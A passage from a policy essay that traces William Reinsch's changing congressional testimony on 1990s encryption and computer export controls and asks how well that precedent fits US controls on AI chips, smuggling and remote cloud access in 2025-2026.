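The House never voted on any of these versions. Goodlatte reintroduced the bill in February 1999 with 205 original cosponsors, up from 55 two years earlier and 13 short of a majority of the House. The cosponsors included the leaders of both parties.

Congress was pushing Reinsch to tighten controls on computers, and some members took opposite positions on computers and encryption. Christopher Cox, whose committee had published the May 1999 report on China, cosponsored the SAFE Act. Floyd Spence, who chaired the Armed Services Committee (the renamed National Security Committee), cited Cox's report as a reason to reject the bill. Spence also noticed that the bill would lift controls on computers containing encryption software, which would undo much of the 1997 law on supercomputer exports.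 Reinsch told Spence's committee that it was a particular pleasure to appear on a matter where they agreed.

### How Reinsch's testimony changed

Reinsch objected to the bill in March 1997, March 1999 and July 1999, each time saying it proposed "export liberalization far beyond what the Administration can entertain". The arguments he made alongside that objection changed a good deal.

Reinsch at first treated foreign competition as a future danger. In March 1997 he warned that foreign firms would meet demand if American companies could not. When Goodlatte's supporters said in May that the technology was already out there, he replied that the two sides disagreed about how true this was. But he conceded that controls imposed by the United States alone would ultimately do the damage Gejdenson described. The policy therefore depended on other countries' cooperation, and Reinsch said that most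 of them were moving in the American direction. His first example was France, which required users to deposit their keys with the government. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, compared the plan to drawing to an inside straight in poker, because one country that refused to join could supply everyone else.

By March 1999 France had relaxed its domestic controls, but Reinsch could point instead to the Wassenaar countries' December 1998 decision to control mass-market encryption above 64 bits. As he told the House Judiciary Committee, however, the decision only required governments to review such exports, which they could still approve.

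He had also lowered his hopes for key recovery, which in 1997 had been the basis of the whole policy. In April 1998 his boss, Commerce Secretary William Daley, said the policy was right but its implementation had failed. From September 22 that year, companies could export encryption of any strength to banks in countries with adequate money-laundering laws. Reinsch explained that banks were closely regulated and had a long history of cooperating with police, so police could get the information without a spare key. From December 31, companies could sell 56-bit products to almost any buyer without promising key recovery, and stronger ones to American subsidiaries and to insurers, health providers and online merchants in 46 countries.

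In March 1999 Reinsch told members of Congress that there was no "one-size-fits-all" solution. He now said that key recovery suited stored data but would not be the preferred solution for e-mail. He also spoke well of "doorbell" products, which let a network's operator give police the readable text or turn off the encryption when a court orders it.

Reinsch no longer disputed the number of foreign products. He accepted a count of 656 and assumed it had grown, but argued that people were slow to use the products because they worried about trust and compatibility. Goodlatte reminded him of his 1996 prediction that the government had two years at most before technology took over. Reinsch did not think that had happened yet, and added that he was generally wrong when he predicted dates.

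Reinsch's weakest answer was about 56-bit keys. A privately funded effort had recently broken one in 22 hours, but he said this was of little use to the FBI or the NSA because it took many computers and a lot of money to read one preselected message. That may be right about police work, but a company protecting a trade secret has to worry about rivals and governments that can spend 22 hours on it. Zoe Lofgren, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, asked why the administration did not at least move to 64 bits. The same equipment would have needed 256 times as long to break a 64-bit key, or nearly eight months.

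The July hearing is the best evidence of Reinsch's own view. Speaking "personally", he told the House Armed Services Committee that the bill would do real harm to security and law enforcement, but that strict controls would also cause commercial damage at some point. He agreed with Freeh that this point had not yet come. His view thus seems to have been close to the official one, though he was more open about the fact that the policy could not last. He added that a review was under way and that he expected an announcement shortly.

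### The reversal and its causes

On September 16, 1999, the White House announced that companies could export encryption of any key length, after a one-time technical review, to private buyers everywhere except seven countries that Washington listed as sponsors of terrorism. They could also sell retail encryption products to foreign governments. Reinsch's bureau published the rule on January 14, 2000.

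| Rule | Exports allowed without key recovery |
|---|---|
| Before December 1996 | 40 bits, with exceptions such as banks |
| December 30, 1996 | 56 bits for two years, if the company was developing key recovery |
| September 22, 1998 | Any strength to banks in approved countries |
| December 31, 1998 | 56 bits to almost any buyer; any strength to selected industries |
| January 14, 2000 | Any strength to almost any private buyer; retail products to most governments |

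The best-supported explanation is that key recovery had failed. In 1997 Litt described the goal as an international standard of key recovery, and denied that the government was only trying to delay the spread of encryption. By early 1999 Reinsch had conceded that key recovery would not be the preferred solution for e-mail, and France had changed its policy. Without key recovery, the controls could still give the NSA more time, but they were much less useful to the FBI. The Justice Department was by then funding a technical centre at the FBI to help police get at encrypted evidence in other ways.

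Pressure from Congress probably determined the timing. The bill had 205 cosponsors and a real chance of passing the House. It would have banned mandatory key recovery and prevented the government from reimposing controls on products it had already freed. McNamara had said she preferred regulation because it was more flexible. By acting first, the administration kept the technical review she valued and the power to change the rules later. Hamre had told Congress on July 1 to expect further relaxation within weeks, so senior defence officials had accepted some loosening while they were still fighting the bill.

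The commercial explanation depends more on predicted losses than actual ones, since Reinsch and Freeh both denied in July that serious damage had occurred. The predictions were still credible, because foreign competitors already existed. Parenty described an Irish company, Baltimore Technologies, that had customers in 40 countries and sold software to upgrade weakened American browsers to 128 bits. The breaking of 56-bit keys added to the pressure because it gave foreign buyers a good reason to reject the strongest product most of them could get from an American supplier.

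The courts mattered for a narrower part of the policy. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who argued that the controls on encryption source code violated his freedom of speech. Two weeks after the White House announcement, the court agreed to rehear the case, so the ruling never became final. The January rule let people post publicly available source code online if they notified the government, which suggests that the lawsuit had some influence. The lawsuit does not explain why the administration also lifted controls on commercial products.

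The electoral explanation has the least direct evidence. Gore was running for president, had announced the earlier policies himself and wanted support from technology companies. But the administration had begun relaxing the controls in 1998, and no official connected the decision to the campaign in testimony.

### Encryption and computers compared

In 1998 Reinsch argued that computers could be uncontrollable even if they failed the foreign availability test. On encryption, he accepted that hundreds of foreign products existed but still defended the controls. These positions are not plainly contradictory, because he had rejected the test only for computers and the two controls had different aims. A control on computers fails if one weapons laboratory gets the machine it wants, but a control meant to stop strong encryption from becoming the normal way to communicate can still work even if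 many individual users get it. By 1999 Reinsch was making roughly this argument when he distinguished availability from use.

That defence works for the NSA's hope of slowing the spread of encryption, but it is weak when applied to the cartels and terrorists whom the administration's witnesses kept mentioning. They were determined buyers too, and Reinsch's argument about computers applied even more strongly to them because they could download encryption software in minutes.

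## What Reinsch concludes about AI chips, and whether the precedent fits

Reinsch rarely writes about export controls, a field he compares to quicksand. When he does, he usually warns that controls that are too strict deprive American companies of the revenue that pays for their next product and give foreign buyers a reason to find or build a substitute, while ones that are too loose let adversaries obtain technology that strengthens their armed forces. He treats the 1990s as evidence of both dangers, although what he now says about those years sometimes differs from what he told Congress at the time.

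### His lessons since 2020

In the CSIS column *Walk the Line* (2020), Reinsch argued that the American military relies on companies that depend on exports. He credited Bill Perry, later Clinton's defense secretary, with seeing that "smart" weapons would need the latest commercial chips and software. The Pentagon therefore had an interest in letting their makers sell abroad, as Reinsch had told the Senate in 1998. He wrote the column about a dispute over Huawei. Factories outside the United States could still supply Huawei with products containing up to 25% controlled American content. Some officials wanted to lower the limit to 10% and count all American content. The commerce secretary backed the tighter rule and the Defense Department opposed it, a reversal of their usual positions.

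As in 1998, the argument is weaker for exports to China. When Reinsch appeared on ChinaTalk's *Trump's Semis Trade Policy* in April 2025, the host, Jordan Schneider, estimated that China accounted for 7 to 15% of revenue at Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Losing that revenue would hurt Nvidia but would hardly ruin it.

Reinsch's account of the Clinton administration's aims has become tidier over time. In 1998 he told senators that officials first asked which computers they could control, and only then which were dangerous. In CSIS's *BIS Redux* (2021), he described a policy of allowing exports of items a generation or two old while holding back the newest ones and the equipment to make them.

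Reinsch has consistently preferred controls on chipmaking tools to controls on chips. In *Properly Protecting U.S. Security* (CSIS, 2021), he wrote that broad chip controls would harm American industry more than China, whereas tool controls make it harder for China to develop a rival industry. In *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge* (CSIS, 2022), he praised the Biden administration for focusing on tools and working with allies, but doubted the value of denying China older tools it already had.

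Reinsch's 2025 column *The Perennial Debate Continues* explains why advocates of control often win. They say that an export "could" harm national security, and their opponents can show that the harm is unlikely but not that it is impossible. One way to resolve the dispute is to study what a particular buyer would do with the item. GAO had faulted the Clinton administration for not doing this.

The same column discussed agreements to sell millions of AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, mostly to American companies there. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that if the United States did not supply such countries, they would turn to China. Reinsch compared this with the late-1990s argument that if foreigners were determined to buy encryption, it was better that they buy American. He agreed with Sacks's policy but thought these were the wrong countries for it,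 because both were "notorious sieves" from which chips would probably reach Russia or China. He did not mention that until September 1999 he had been testifying against the bill to free encryption exports.

In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* treats this as a sign that export controls are spreading from hardware to AI systems themselves. Reinsch responded in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* by listing earlier cases, including high-performance computers and encryption, in which strict controls had pushed buyers towards alternatives. He thought hawks overlook the harm that controls do to American industry, while doves ignore the likelihood that mass exports will end up in China and Russia. He expected Anthropic to satisfy the government with better cyber defences and testing, but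 doubted that any such fix would last. He therefore repeated his longstanding advice to "run faster" than the competition.

This is sound advice, but a licensing officer could not decide what to approve from it alone. It is also compatible with controls, as Reinsch recognised in 2022 when he wrote that holding an adversary back increases the distance while the United States tries to run faster.

### What has changed since 1998

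Reinsch now thinks leakage matters more than it once did. When the United States had no hostile near-competitor, he writes, some technology always leaked and it made little difference. With China close behind, especially in AI, it can make a lot of difference. In 1998 he had used leakage as an argument against computer controls, because China could get the few machines it needed anyway. The two positions are compatible, because leaks can become more harmful without becoming easier to stop. But the newer position implies that giving up on a control would do more harm than before.

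He has also described a less strict test of success. On ChinaTalk he imagined Iran needing 100,000 centrifuges for its nuclear programme. A government that tries to stop every one will fail, he said, but it might limit Iran to 25,000, make each one cost five times as much and extend the timetable from three years to ten. Such a control would still fail the controllability test he presented to the Senate in 1998.

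### Lewis, Estevez and Feith

James Lewis, one of the negotiators of the Wassenaar Arrangement, takes a harsher view of the 1990s controls. Writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, he lists computers and encryption among the technologies in which the United States sacrificed a lead through export controls without weakening any opponent. He says MTOPS limits failed because buyers could combine chips that fell below the threshold and because regulators had to keep raising it. He expects AI chip controls to end the same way and to leave China with a stronger chip industry.

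Lewis is right that the thresholds could not keep up. His claim that foreign companies were displacing American software makers before 1999 goes further than the evidence from the time, which was mostly predictions of losses. In an earlier CSIS piece, *The End of Export Controls*, Lewis was more selective. He recommended selling China chips but not the means of producing them, and said joint controls with Japan and the Netherlands had set China back years.

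Alan Estevez, who ran Reinsch's old bureau under President Biden, told The Wire China in 2026 that the chip controls are useful until China can produce something as good, and that the United States has to keep advancing in the meantime. David Feith of the Hudson Institute went further, arguing to the Senate in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that China cannot match American chips in quality or quantity and is falling further behind. Neither man discusses the 1990s computer rules, but their claims are relevant to the arguments Reinsch made for loosening those rules.

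All four want to keep advanced chipmaking tools out of China, so their real disagreement is about the chips.

### How many firms can make them

Reinsch's case against computer controls in 1998 depended on chips being plentiful, but in AI they are the scarce part. Nvidia and its American rival AMD design the leading chips, and Feith names two examples of allied factories that can make the most advanced ones, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. Those factories depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which the Dutch company ASML developed to print very fine circuits. The American and Dutch governments have kept that equipment from China since 2019. Reinsch noted in 2021 that there were few competitive manufacturers and that they were in countries that shared American concerns.

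Feith cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1 to 2% of American output. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) seem much more worried about Chinese production. In *The Lithography Loophole*, they calculate that China's several hundred older lithography machines can print millions of high-end logic dies, the pieces of silicon that go into AI chips, in 2026.

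These figures are closer than they look. Feith also says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. At that ratio, 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents would be about 310,000 to 1.3 million Huawei chips, and the number of dies would be higher still because some fail and some share a package. So China can probably make a lot of AI chips, but not enough to offset their lower quality.

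The number of makers is a weaker guide to whether licensing can keep chips from a buyer. According to Feith, independent analysts estimate that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. Estevez describes smuggling as a drip that cannot deliver the volume China needs. If the median is roughly right, he underestimates it. Even so, a buyer who needs hundreds of thousands of chips is easier to hinder than a weapons laboratory that needs ten computers. This difference in scale is the best reason to think that AI chip controls can achieve more than the MTOPS rules did.

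### Is computing power a choke point?

Reinsch denied in 1998 that computing power was a choke point for weapons, but Feith calls it China's principal choke point in AI. Developers need computing power to train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Feith notes that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described the shortage of advanced chips as a major constraint. The executives may be complaining partly because they want to buy American chips, but Chinese companies have also put great effort into smuggling them.

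The shortage has not stopped Chinese AI, however. When his interviewer said that Chinese companies were by some measures level with American ones, Estevez answered that his bureau had never expected a huge gap. Chinese laboratories also save computing power through distillation, which means training their own model on answers collected in bulk from a stronger one. So computing power is not strictly a choke point for AI, meaning an input whose denial ends a programme, but it constrains AI developers much more than it constrained bomb designers.

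Most of this evidence concerns commercial laboratories, whereas Estevez says the controls were meant to slow military AI. An army may be able to do a lot with smaller models that need far fewer chips. Lewis makes a similar point about the 1990s, when buyers could build militarily useful systems from older chips.

### Clusters and per-chip limits

Until January 2026, the United States presumed it would refuse licences to export advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for chips below limits on both total processing performance (TPP) and how fast the chip can exchange data with its memory. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations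 a second has a TPP of 16,000. Nvidia's H200, which is less advanced than its current Blackwell chips, is below both limits.

| | Computer rule of 1996, for China | Chip rule of January 2026, for China |
|---|---|---|
| What officials rate | A whole computer | A single chip |
| Limit | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers; 2,000 for military ones | TPP of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second |
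| Below the limit | No licence needed | Licence still needed; case-by-case review |
| Above the limit | Licence needed | Presumption of refusal |
| Cap on quantity | None | Half the number of units of that product sold for use in the United States |

Clustering undermined the MTOPS limits, but it works differently for AI, where American companies also link thousands of chips to train a model. A Chinese company can reach a given total by clustering weaker chips, but Estevez points out that its system would be more complicated, use more electricity and cost more. It would also need more chips. Limits on each chip don't restrict how many China can buy, so the cap in the January rule is arguably more important than either technical threshold. The cap is generous, though, since China could receive up to a third of combined American and Chinese purchases of a product.

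The memory limit addresses another gap in MTOPS. The old formula measured arithmetic, but a chip used to answer users' questions can spend much of its time fetching data. Feith says the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, was useful for running AI on a large scale because of its fast memory.

Lewis's point about outdated thresholds applies less well so far. Officials in the 1990s raised the MTOPS limits because ordinary computers on the world market had reached them. By Feith's account, Huawei's newest chip still lags the H100 of 2022, so foreign supply did not force Washington to allow sales of the H200. Estevez says he would not have allowed them, because the H200 is "multiples better" than the limit his bureau had set. The January rule resembles the policy Reinsch now attributes to the Clinton years, which was to sell technology that was a generation old, though he has not made that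 comparison himself. One difference is that buyers in the 1990s could often find the older item elsewhere.

### Do controls create competitors?

Reinsch said in April 2025 that the Biden-era chip controls had sped up China's decade-old strategy but had not changed it. Lewis goes further, saying that American controls inspired China to invest more in chips. Estevez and Feith reply that Beijing set out to become self-sufficient before the controls existed. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without any comparable American restrictions.

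The 1990s are a weaker precedent for AI chips than Reinsch's 2026 list implies. He includes high-performance computers among the cases where controls pushed buyers towards foreign alternatives, but American exporters could not name a Tier 3 sale they had lost to a foreign competitor. Nobody tested his 1998 prediction that foreign rivals would soon appear. Encryption is a better example because hundreds of foreign products existed, but a small company can write encryption software without being able to build an advanced chip factory.

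Chinese behaviour in 2026 partly supports both sides. Washington had agreed to sell the H200, but Feith says China had received none by April, possibly because some officials wanted to force its laboratories to use Huawei. That suggests Beijing will pursue self-reliance even when it can buy American chips. On the other hand, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports Chinese analysts' view that tighter controls could limit access to computing power while demand for cheap AI services speeds the move to domestic chips.

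How much this matters depends on how fast Chinese factories improve. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projected the ratio of US computing power to that of Chinese firms in 2030, including what those firms rent abroad.

| US policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent chips through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
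| Strict enforcement, and no H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in both columns. But if strict enforcement itself caused Chinese production to grow quickly instead of slowly, the US lead in 2030 would be fivefold, no better than under the looser policy. Lewis is right about the chips only if the controls have an effect about that large. Reinsch's claim that the controls hasten China's progress is easier to accept, and even if it is true, they could still be worthwhile for some years.

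### Renting chips from abroad

The MTOPS rules applied when an exporter shipped a computer, and Commerce's later inspections mostly checked where it was. A Chinese company can use cloud computing to train a model on chips that stay in Malaysia, and an inspector would find all of them where they were supposed to be.

Estevez considers this riskier than smuggling, so while Reinsch worries that chips sold to the Gulf will leave the region, Estevez worries more about who will use them there.

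The bureau tried to close the gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said it wanted to align protections on remote use with those on physical shipments. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement on remote access and smuggling, together with an end to H200 sales, would increase the American lead in computing power in 2027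 from six times to twelve times.

Reinsch took up the subject within days. CSIS lists a podcast episode with him about remote-access controls, dated November 23, and a column titled *Loopholes Are for Exporters, Not Just Taxpayers*, dated November 24.

To enforce the rule, the bureau has to know who is renting chips in other countries' data centres. It can learn this mainly from the companies that run the centres and from foreign governments. Estevez puts its enforcement staff at about 175 agents. In *Management Matters*, written months before the rule, Reinsch complained that the bureau's leaders had told staff not to keep in touch with industry and had limited their travel to meet foreign counterparts. He called these the leaders' two biggest management mistakes.
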